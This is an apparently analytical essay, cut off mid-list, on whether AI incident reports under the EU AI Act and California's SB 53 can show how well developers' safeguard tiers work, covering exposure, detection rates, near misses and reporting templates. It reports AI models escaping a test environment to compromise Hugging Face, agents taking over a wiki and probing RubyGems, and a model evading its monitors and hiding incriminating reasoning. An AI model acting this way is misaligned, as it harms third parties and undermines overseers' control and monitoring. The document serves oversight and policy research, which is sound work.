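# AI incident reporting laws as a source of data on whether safeguard tiers work

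## What an incident record needs before it can test a safeguard tier

AI incident reporting laws require companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, to notify a government body when certain things go wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large frontier developers to report to the state.

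Officials can use AI incident reports as warnings, and researchers might also use them as data. Developers apply tiered safeguards to their strongest models and expect stricter tiers to prevent more harm, but there are almost no public figures on how often harm occurs under each tier. Incident reports could supply these figures, depending on what they contain, but a count of incidents is not enough.

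### Safeguard tiers in the current frameworks

A safeguard tier is a named grade of protective measures that a developer applies to a model, usually stricter for more capable models. The measures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), monitoring, limits on who may use the model, and security against theft of its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy). Developers describe their approach in published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve of these frameworks. It defines a capability threshold as the point at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations, so the threshold is distinct from the mitigations themselves.

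Anthropic came close to a safeguard tier in the strict sense with its ASL-3 standards (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). A model that reached certain capability thresholds had to meet the ASL-3 standard for deployment or for security. The deployment plan of October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps in the public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, had four layers: access controls that vary with the user, classifiers that filter prompts and answers in real time, slower classifiers that check again afterwards, and a rapid response to jailbreaks (techniques for getting round safeguards). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. It now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers monitoring, sandboxing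 and blocking classifiers as parts of a long argument about risk, and lists changed thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The Risk Report covering a given month is probably a better guide than an ASL number to what protected a particular model that month.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical capability thresholds for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High for biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards that meet a matching High standard before outside release. OpenAI had not yet written a Critical standard in April 2025, and it committed to halting further development of a model that reached Critical until it had one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, uses Tiers 1 to 3 instead. These tiers grade what a model can do,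 not its safeguards, and for biological and cyber threats the wording of Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeats that of High and Critical. OpenAI tailors the safeguards separately, to the model and how users can access it. The EU Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the AI Act, similarly uses "systemic risk tiers" to mean levels of danger defined mainly by capability.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability, with Critical Capability Levels for severe risks and, since April 2026, Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear earlier. The company grades its security for model weights into several levels, but not its deployment safeguards. For deployment, it applies, assesses and reviews measures, and it may wait to choose specific ones until a model reaches the relevant capability level. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s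 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed a heightened security standard, Security Level 2+, but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Comparing tiers is difficult because only some of the safeguards have a name that an incident report could cite. For the rest, a report would have to list each measure.

### Capability level, announced safeguards and tier in force

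People often confuse a model's capability level, the safeguards its developer has announced for it, and the tier in force, meaning the safeguards running on the copy involved in an incident when it happened. These do not closely match for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026.

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026) outline its safeguards, which include more robust refusals, classifiers, and a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. An incident report that gave only the model's name would not show which safeguard tier was in force, because the tier depends on who is using the model and for what. Ordinary accounts get the default configuration, while the model refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. OpenAI planned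 to open the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and then, through its Daybreak Blue programme, to more people doing defensive work. In one of the company's own tests, the safeguards ran in observation-only mode.

An incident record needs to show which safeguards were running at the time. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards to allow full testing of cyber risks. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes its production safeguards of the time would have prevented the incident. This is a company's judgement about something that did not happen, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, recording the incident as a failure of the production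 tier would be a mistake, because those safeguards were not running. The incident is better evidence about the isolation controls around the test, which were running when the models got past them.

### Calibration, exposure and detection

Calibration means checking a tier's expected protection against the rate of bad outcomes observed under it. The expectation has to come from somewhere, and developers mostly put it in words: OpenAI's criterion is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Their test results allow something sharper. On its cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 59%. So 8.5% got past the model's own refusals instead of 41%. If real attackers resembled the test set, successes against that one layer should fall by a factor of nearly five. Incident data could in principle confirm or contradict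 a forecast of this kind, provided that they yield a rate:

rate = incidents / exposure

Exposure is the amount of use or running time during which an incident could have happened, such as the number of conversations or the hours agents ran with access to tools. Ten incidents would be alarming in a thousand hours but might be a good result in a billion.

Nobody notices every incident, though. The detection rate is the share of incidents that someone notices and can therefore report, which gives a second formula:

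observed incidents = true incidents × detection rate

Dividing by exposure, the observed rate under a tier equals the true rate multiplied by the detection rate. The comparison between a strict tier and a loose one then becomes:

observed strict rate / observed loose rate = (true strict rate / true loose rate) × (strict detection rate / loose detection rate)

The detection term distorts comparisons between tiers because stricter tiers tend to include more monitoring. Suppose a loose tier has 40 incidents in ten million hours and its monitors catch 20% of them, while a strict tier has 10 in the same number of hours and its monitors catch 80%. Each tier then has eight incidents on record, so the data show no improvement even though the strict tier cut incidents by three quarters.

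OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs and did not cover every run with tools. It then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and, after 7 August, for all use of Astra with tools. Wider monitoring should raise the number of known incidents even if the models behave as before.

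Detection rates can also vary between models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. Flag counts are rarely reported with the number of tasks, as this one was. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to. If the monitors caught Astra's misbehaviour only half as often as Sol's, the true rates would be about equal. I doubt they are, because OpenAI's other alignment tests point to a real improvement, but Astra did not necessarily misbehave half as often as Sol.

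Differences in model capability also distort comparisons between tiers. Developers reserve the strictest tier for the most dangerous models, so it could show more incidents than a looser tier even if its safeguards work as intended. Comparing one model version under two tiers is more reliable because capability stays the same. Arrangements like Daybreak Blue make that possible, although people doing defensive security work differ from the general public in ways that also affect the incident rate.

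### The fields of a usable record

The formulas require an exposure figure for the same model version, tier and period as the incidents. They also require linkage, the ability to match an incident report to the model version and the tier in force. The record should include the date, because developers change safeguards without renaming the model. It should also include the hazard the tier was meant to address, because a biological weapons classifier has not failed when an agent deletes someone's files. The record must distinguish a safeguard that failed from one that was absent, since an incident with the classifier switched off is evidence about the decision to switch it off, not about how well it works. Finally, the record should rate severity on a scale that includes near misses.

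The two records below are invented and concern the same event.

| Field | Complete record | Record without the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 March | 14 March |
| Model version | Model K, version 2.1 | Model K, version 2.1 |
| Tier in force | Tier 3: default access, real-time classifier on | Not stated |
| Hazard | Help with biological weapons | Help with biological weapons |
| Safeguard failed or absent | Classifier ran and missed the request; later monitoring caught it | Model answered a request that it should have refused |
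| Severity | Near miss; developer closed the account, no harm | Near miss; developer closed the account, no harm |
| Exposure | 40 million conversations with version 2.1 under Tier 3 in March | 41 million conversations with version 2.1 in March |

Suppose that the developer also offers version 2.1 to vetted laboratories under a looser Tier 2, with the classifier off, and that the laboratories account for the remaining one million conversations. With the complete record, a researcher can attribute the near miss to Tier 3, a rate of one in 40 million. If the record omitted the tier, the near miss could equally have happened in a laboratory, at a rate of one in a million. A near miss under Tier 3 would call for a repair to the classifier, while one in a laboratory would call for a change to the rules on who may work without it. The researcher could still calculate a rate for version 2.1 as a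 whole, but that rate would not show how well either tier works.

An incident report need not state the tier if someone can look it up elsewhere. One possible source is the Model Report, in which a signatory of the EU Code of Practice describes a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office. This works for a model with a single set of safeguards, but not for Model K, because its version and date fit both tiers. Safeguards can also change between updates to the Model Report. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Reports of its most capable models, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. In August 2026, it changed its monitoring rules within weeks.

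The developer usually has the missing facts or can get them. Under its incident response plan, OpenAI investigates an incident's root cause, scope and impact, then decides whether the law requires a report and gathers the relevant information for the authorities. The plan also covers more kinds of incidents than the company must report, so its files may include incidents that a government database lacks.

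### Why near misses matter

A near miss is an event in which a safeguard failed or was nearly defeated but no serious harm followed. The harms that the tiers exist to prevent are very large and, one hopes, very rare. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars. Two tiers may both run for years with no such event, in which case counting these events cannot show which tier is better. Even with none over N units of exposure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence.

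Near misses are more common than disasters, and they can show which layer failed. Under layered safeguards of the kind Anthropic planned for ASL-3, a dangerous request has to get past several barriers. If one in 100 passes the real-time classifier and one in 50 of those also escapes later monitoring, then one in 5,000 gets past both. A researcher can estimate the two fractions without waiting for a disaster. The second has to be measured on requests that have already passed the classifier, because a disguise that works on one layer may well work on the next.

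Developers produce some of this evidence deliberately. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for attacking the company's own safeguards. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic compared this system with bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks, on its biological-weapons classifiers. A jailbreak found this way is a safeguard failure that causes no harm. The results show that a classifier has a weakness but not how often anyone exploits it, because people paid to break a classifier are not a representative sample of its users.

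Near-miss counts can mislead because a tier that stops attacks at a late stage turns some harms into near misses, so its count may rise as its protection improves. Monitors also stop innocent work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no direct connection to cybersecurity. If every alarm counted as a near miss, the most cautious tier would look the worst. A record should therefore include only confirmed events and note how far each one got.

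Google DeepMind already considers the historical incidence and severity of related events when it decides whether a model's remaining misuse risk is acceptable for external deployment. A regulator with linked records from several developers could supply better figures for that decision than one company can collect alone.

How much the European, Californian and New York laws can help depends on how they define an incident, what they require developers to record, and who can see the reports. A narrow definition leaves out near misses. The most important things to record are the safeguard tier in force and the exposure. If only the developer and one government office can see the reports, nobody else can do the calculation.

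## The EU AI Act: serious-incident reports to the AI Office

By July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The AI Act describes the reporting duty briefly and in general terms. Most of the detail that could link an incident to a safeguard tier comes from the EU Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

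### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on these models, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

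Article 55(1)(c) (quoted in full in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) requires these providers to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". They must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, "without undue delay". The article doesn't set a deadline in days or list what a report should include.

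Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An event counts as a serious incident only if harm has occurred. If a classifier misses a request for help with a biological weapon and the developer closes the account before any harm occurs, there is no serious incident, even though the classifier failed. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* pointed out in September 2026 that the law is also unclear about how serious an event must be before it has to be reported.

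Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment or health care, to report serious incidents to national authorities instead of the AI Office. BABL AI's *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting* lists their deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and two days for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure. One event can trigger both duties, and Latham & Watkins advise companies under both regimes to align their reporting processes where possible. A national authority gives each Article 73 report a reference number, but the Code has no item for that number in a report to the AI Office. Anyone combining the two sets of reports would therefore have to find duplicates from dates and descriptions.

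### A definition written for AI systems

Article 3(49) refers to the malfunctioning of an AI system, but Article 55 puts the duty on the provider of a model. Under Recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A chatbot is therefore a system, and so, most likely, is an agent, in which software runs a model in a loop and gives it tools. The mismatch causes the most trouble when one company supplies the model and another builds the system. If a clinic's software, built on another company's model, gives advice that kills a patient, the model provider could argue that the system malfunctioned but the model did not. The Code makes that argument harder for signatories, because their deadlines run from the model's direct or indirect involvement in the harm.

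The European Commission (2025) has published draft guidance on the definition, but it covers only Article 73 and expressly excludes reports under Article 55. The best textual support for a broad reading is the EU AI Act's *Recital 115*, under which a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The word "development" suggests that incidents before release count too.

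The text also supports the opposite view. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on models that are not yet on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, which does not describe a model that escapes from a simulation well. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this as an open question in the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. The answer matters for safeguard data because developers often run models with fewer safeguards during tests.

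It is also unclear which cybersecurity breaches developers must report. The Safety & Security Chapter sets a reporting deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach", including the theft of model weights by an intruder or by the model itself. Article 3(49) does not list such breaches, and the chapter's glossary says the Act's definition prevails wherever the two conflict. A breach that disables a power grid is clearly a serious incident. If someone has copied a model's weights but not yet used them, the developer would have to decide whether the loss is already serious harm to property. Yet preventing that theft is the purpose of the security part of a safeguard tier. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, but that it may not require reports of future incidents.

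### Signatories and non-signatories

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

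Article 55 applies equally to companies that have not signed the Code. Under Article 55(2), a non-signatory must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It could follow the Code's reporting rules, but it could also send the AI Office a few pages of prose, provided that they contain the relevant information and arrive without undue delay. Only signatories' reports are therefore sure to have comparable fields.

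### The contents and timing of a report

Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents throughout the model lifecycle. Measure 9.2 lists nine items that signatories must track, document and report. The right-hand column of the table below shows how each item can be used to judge a safeguard tier.

| Item | First due | Use for judging a safeguard tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Initial report | Narrows down which safeguards were running |
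| 2. Harm and victims | Initial report | Gives the severity |
| 3. Chain of events | Initial report | Shows how far the event got and past which barriers |
| 4. Model involved | Initial report | Leads to the right Model Report |
| 5. Material on the model's involvement | Initial report | Shows how sure the developer is that its model contributed |
| 6. The developer's response | Initial report | Dates any later change in safeguards |
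| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Initial report | Little |
| 8. Root cause analysis | Final report | Identifies safeguards that failed or that someone got round |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring | Final report | May include near misses |

Signatories provide this information to the best of their knowledge and note any item they do not yet have. They may adjust the level of detail to the severity of the incident, and they redact what other EU law forbids them to share, so a compliant report can contain little information.

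The deadline for the initial report depends on the type of harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a person's death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations.

The days count from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. Suspicion with reasonable likelihood is enough to require a report, and there is an exception for "exceptional circumstances". Until the incident is resolved, the signatory updates its report at least every four weeks. A final report with all nine items is due within 60 days of resolution. The Code considers an incident resolved when the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related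 systemic risks.

Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and resolves the incident on 15 May. The initial report is due by 6 March and the updates by 3 April and 1 May. The final report is due by 14 July, 135 days after the developer learned of the breach. The updates must add information as it becomes available, so the AI Office may learn the root cause sooner. But the Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, and therefore none for completing the analysis of which safeguard failed.

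The number of reports may not match the number of incidents. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, signatories may include them all in the reports on the first. One set of reports could therefore cover five uses of the same jailbreak, and a single long incident could produce half a dozen reports. To calculate an incident rate, an official would have to read the reports and count the incidents in them.

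Signatories keep their documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. That is long enough to compare several generations of models. They are supposed to collect the information before they know that an incident has occurred, because logs may otherwise be lost or overwritten. To find incidents, they review sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and help users and other companies report problems. For their own monitoring, they only have to consider a list of example methods, including bug bounties, user feedback and logging, so two signatories can comply equally well and still detect incidents at quite different rates.

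### The Commission's template

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a reporting template for models with systemic risk. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the template's fields as in line with the information required under Commitment 9. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) summarised the Commission's aim as promoting consistent and transparent reporting. A common form makes reports easier to compare, but Commitment 9 has no item for the safeguard tier in force or for exposure, so a template that follows it closely will not collect that information.

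The template may also make it hard to follow an incident from one report to the next. act legal remarked that, given the staged deadlines, "one would expect" a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the template has none. The Commission's form for Article 73, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has this field, with options for initial, follow-up, combined and final reports. It also has separate fields for the dates when the incident occurred, when it was detected, and when the company realised it had to report. The gap between incident and detection is useful for judging a safeguard tier, because a long gap suggests that monitoring is weak and that other incidents remain undiscovered, but Commitment 9 does not include a detection date.

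### Linking a report to the safeguards

The AI Office has to combine the incident report with the developer's Model Report to learn which safeguard tier was in force. Commitment 7 requires signatories to produce this Model Report before they place a model on the market, and to give the AI Office access to it.

The official would begin with the name of the model. Under the Code's glossary, one model may have many versions, including versions with different safeguards, and "model" means the relevant version or versions "as the context requires". On a sensible reading, a signatory should therefore name the version involved. An explicit field for the version would be safer, because a company could write only the product name and claim to have answered the question.

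The official then looks up that version in the Model Report. Measure 7.1 requires a description of the versions on the market or in use, including how their systemic risk mitigations differ. Measure 7.3 requires a description of all safety mitigations, how they withstand attack, and their limitations, and a similar description for security mitigations. Each updated Model Report has a version number, a date and a list of changes, so the official can choose the report that was current when the incident began.

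The root cause analysis may then settle any remaining doubt. It must cover the inputs, the model's outputs and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". In the invented example of Model K, version 2.1 ran with a real-time classifier for the public (Tier 3) and without it for vetted laboratories (Tier 2). Suppose the event in March had caused serious harm. If the developer found that someone had disguised a request to get past the classifier, the official could rule out the laboratories, because they had no classifier. If the developer reported only that the model failed to refuse, the event could have occurred in either tier. The Code does not require signatories to list the safeguards that worked or those they had switched off, although a thorough account of the contributing factors would include both.

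The official can also check whether the developer kept to its own plan. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define systemic risk tiers, and their safety frameworks must describe in general terms which safeguards they would need at each tier. The official could compare that plan with the safeguards in the Model Report, and both with the safeguard that failed. A harmful incident in which every planned safeguard was running would be evidence that the plan was too weak. If the developer had left one out, the incident would be much weaker evidence about the plan.

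#### Changes since the last Model Report

The link is weakest when safeguards have changed since the last update. Under Measure 7.6, signatories update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable. Removing a classifier might well meet that condition, but adding one would not, because it strengthens the case. The Model Report is therefore more likely to be out of date when safeguards have been strengthened, and an official who relied on it could attribute an incident to a weaker tier than the one in place.

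For their most capable models, signatories also provide an update at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged. Propensities are the model's behavioural tendencies, and affordances include the tools and level of oversight that its surroundings provide. A developer might conclude that replacing a separate classifier changes none of the three. When safeguards depend on the user, as GPT-6 Astra's do, even a timely update describing the available configurations cannot show which one a particular account had on a particular day.

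#### Internal models

Developers must report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, but they don't have to write a Model Report until they are about to release the model. If a model causes a serious incident during training or internal testing, the AI Office may receive an incident report without a Model Report for that model. The developer's Model Reports for earlier models would help a little, since they describe at a high level the new safeguards the developer intends to use in the next six months.

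More information should be available when an incident involves an internal version of a model already on the market. Measure 7.1 covers versions that the developer itself uses, so the Model Report should describe a research copy with reduced safeguards. But the description may be too general to establish which safeguards were running on the copy that caused the incident.

#### Missing usage figures

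The Code does not require signatories to report how many conversations or hours of agent activity took place under each set of safeguards. A Model Report describes how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it, but the description can be entirely in words, without figures. An appendix to the Code lists the number of users as a possible source of systemic risk, so some developers may include it in their analysis. But a total number of users would not show how much use took place under a particular tier in a particular period, such as Tier 3 in March.

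The AI Office could ask for the missing facts. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed, current description of their safety mitigations and to hand it over on request. They must keep this documentation for at least 10 years after a model's release. The measure does not expressly require them to keep every past version of the description, so the AI Office would do well to ask soon after an incident. Article 91 of the Act gives the Commission a more general power to request information from providers, whether or not they have signed the Code. An official could use it to ask which model version was involved in each incident, which safeguards were running on it, and how much use that configuration had during the period. A single standard request of this kind would fill most of the gaps in linkage without changing the law.

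Officials might not have time to analyse the answers. In 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety & Security Chapter supported proposals to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

### Near misses and the developers' own estimates

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories do not have to report a near miss on its own. They report it to the AI Office in item 9 of an incident report, as part of a pattern that they "can reasonably" assume is connected to a serious incident.

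This rule makes the reported near misses a biased sample. If one tier had 200 near misses in a year and one related serious incident, while another had 300 near misses and no serious incident, the AI Office could receive reports of all 200 near misses from the first tier and none from the second. An official who saw only the reports could not tell that the second tier had come close to failure more often, or calculate what share of near misses turn into harm.

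Hennis (2026) observed in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act never mentions near misses, while the Code requires signatories to consider them when they identify risks, reassess their safety frameworks and update their Model Reports. Hennis compared this to a second, lower tier of reporting, but the comparison fits what companies record much better than what they send to the AI Office. The AI Office can still learn about some near misses that had no connection to a serious incident, because a developer must revise its Model Report, and explain why in the list of changes, if a near miss seriously weakens its case that a model is acceptably safe.

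Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, taking into account what they have learned from serious incidents. These estimates go into the Model Report, along with a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. Calibration needs a stated expectation of how much protection a tier gives, and these entries are the closest thing to one in European law.

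Under Measure 3.4, developers may give a risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", which no quantity of incident data can show to be wrong. Incident data can test a probability, though. Suppose that five developers each put the chance of a certain harm at 2% a year with safeguards running, and that two of them report it in the same year. If the estimates were right and the risks independent, two or more such incidents would occur in only about one year in 260. The AI Office would have good reason to think that the developers were overconfident. It would not need usage figures, because the estimates are per year. The assumption of independence is a weak point, since one new jailbreak might work on several companies' models at once.

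Measure 4.1 gives developers a reason to make this check themselves. They must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin should reflect, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" and the chance that people get around or disable the safeguards. To apply this properly, a developer has to know how accurate its past estimates were, and it will usually have too few incidents of its own to tell.

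### Confidentiality and access for researchers

The AI Office handles information it receives under the Safety & Security Chapter according to Article 78 of the Act. As the AI Office's Code describes it, the article requires recipients to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, in particular intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. These protections are justified because a root cause analysis may contain the prompt that defeated a classifier, and because companies would probably write less candid reports if they expected competitors to read them.

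As a result, outside researchers have no regular way to see incident reports. They could request one under the EU's general law on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or an ongoing investigation. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. These summaries describe safeguards only at a high level, and signatories may remove sensitive details. No equivalent measure covers serious incidents, so a researcher could learn roughly which safeguards a developer uses without learning when they failed.

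The Code gives independent evaluators better access to the models themselves. To support monitoring after release, signatories give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an existing one. Evaluators can compare the two versions and publish the results, which the developer can normally delay by no more than 30 business days. These comparisons can measure the safeguards' effect under test conditions, but not how often the safeguards fail in ordinary use.

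The AI Office could publish combined figures, such as the number of incidents per million agent hours under each type of safeguard, without revealing trade secrets. However, with only 5 to 15 companies in the system, readers might guess which one an unusual figure came from. Combining several years of data would reduce that risk, but it would also mix results from old and new safeguards.

### Enforcement and the first known reports

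The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, as Hennis notes. On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers of these models its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

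The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, has had little effect on this part of the Act. It would postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and with them the Article 73 reports, but the Commission noted in the accompanying explanation that the obligations for general-purpose models already applied. The proposal would also make the AI Office the supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. That could help with linkage, because one office would oversee both the model and the product in which it failed.

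In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures about recent intrusions insufficient. The questions about monitoring are promising for calibration because the answers could reveal the detection rate as well as the safeguards.

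Only one formal report is reasonably certain from public sources. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to both Euractiv and Bastians and Herbosch. Sources conflict on whether OpenAI also reported another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a forum. On 7 September, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said while discussing the wiki that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Hennis took this to be a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported Hugging Face but not the wiki. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, in which case his statement is consistent with Euractiv's account. The Commission had not disclosed when the report arrived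 or under which article OpenAI filed it.

A Commission spokesperson also told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that its agents used in May. Independent security researchers disclosed the case and alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a vulnerability. OpenAI said that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

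It is far from clear that either the wiki or the RubyGems case was a serious incident under Article 3(49). In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the Code's deadlines do not cover an event like the wiki takeover. Euractiv inferred from OpenAI's choices that the company may be reading the duty rather narrowly. Those choices would be lawful if that reading is correct. The Code's statement that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing" is meant to make a broader reading less risky for companies.

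Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, wrote at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such events. For signatories of the Code this is too strong as a description of the rules, which fix both the deadlines and the contents. It is fair as a description of the decision that comes first, whether an event counts as a serious incident at all. That decision adds another term to the formula for observed incidents:

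reported incidents = true incidents × detection rate × share of detected incidents that the developer reports

If one company reports nine in ten of the incidents it detects, including borderline cases, and another reports three in ten, the first will appear three times as dangerous even if their safeguards and monitoring are equally good. A researcher could correct for this only by seeing the cases each company decided not to report, and the Code does not require companies to send a list of them.

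## California's SB 53: critical safety incident reports

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and defines a reportable event more narrowly than the EU does. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use its term for such an event, "critical safety incident".

The law applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must explain how they limit catastrophic risk.

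### The four kinds of critical safety incident

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation, any of these events is a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
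- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions discussed below.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes information already publicly available in a similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did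 not materially contribute.

Every type of incident except deception therefore requires that someone has already been harmed. For stolen weights and loss of control, one injured person is enough. For a catastrophic risk, the natural reading is that the harm itself must pass the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, although a lawyer could argue that a smaller harm from the same risk also counts. On the natural reading, a developer would not have to report a cyberattack that its model carried out on its own and that caused $900 million of damage, if the model injured no one and did not deceive the developer.

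Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before any harm occurs, but it has to meet five conditions at once:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques. Openly ignoring an instruction is not enough.
2. It deceives its developer, as opposed to a user or another company.
3. The deception serves to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
4. It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
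5. The way it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

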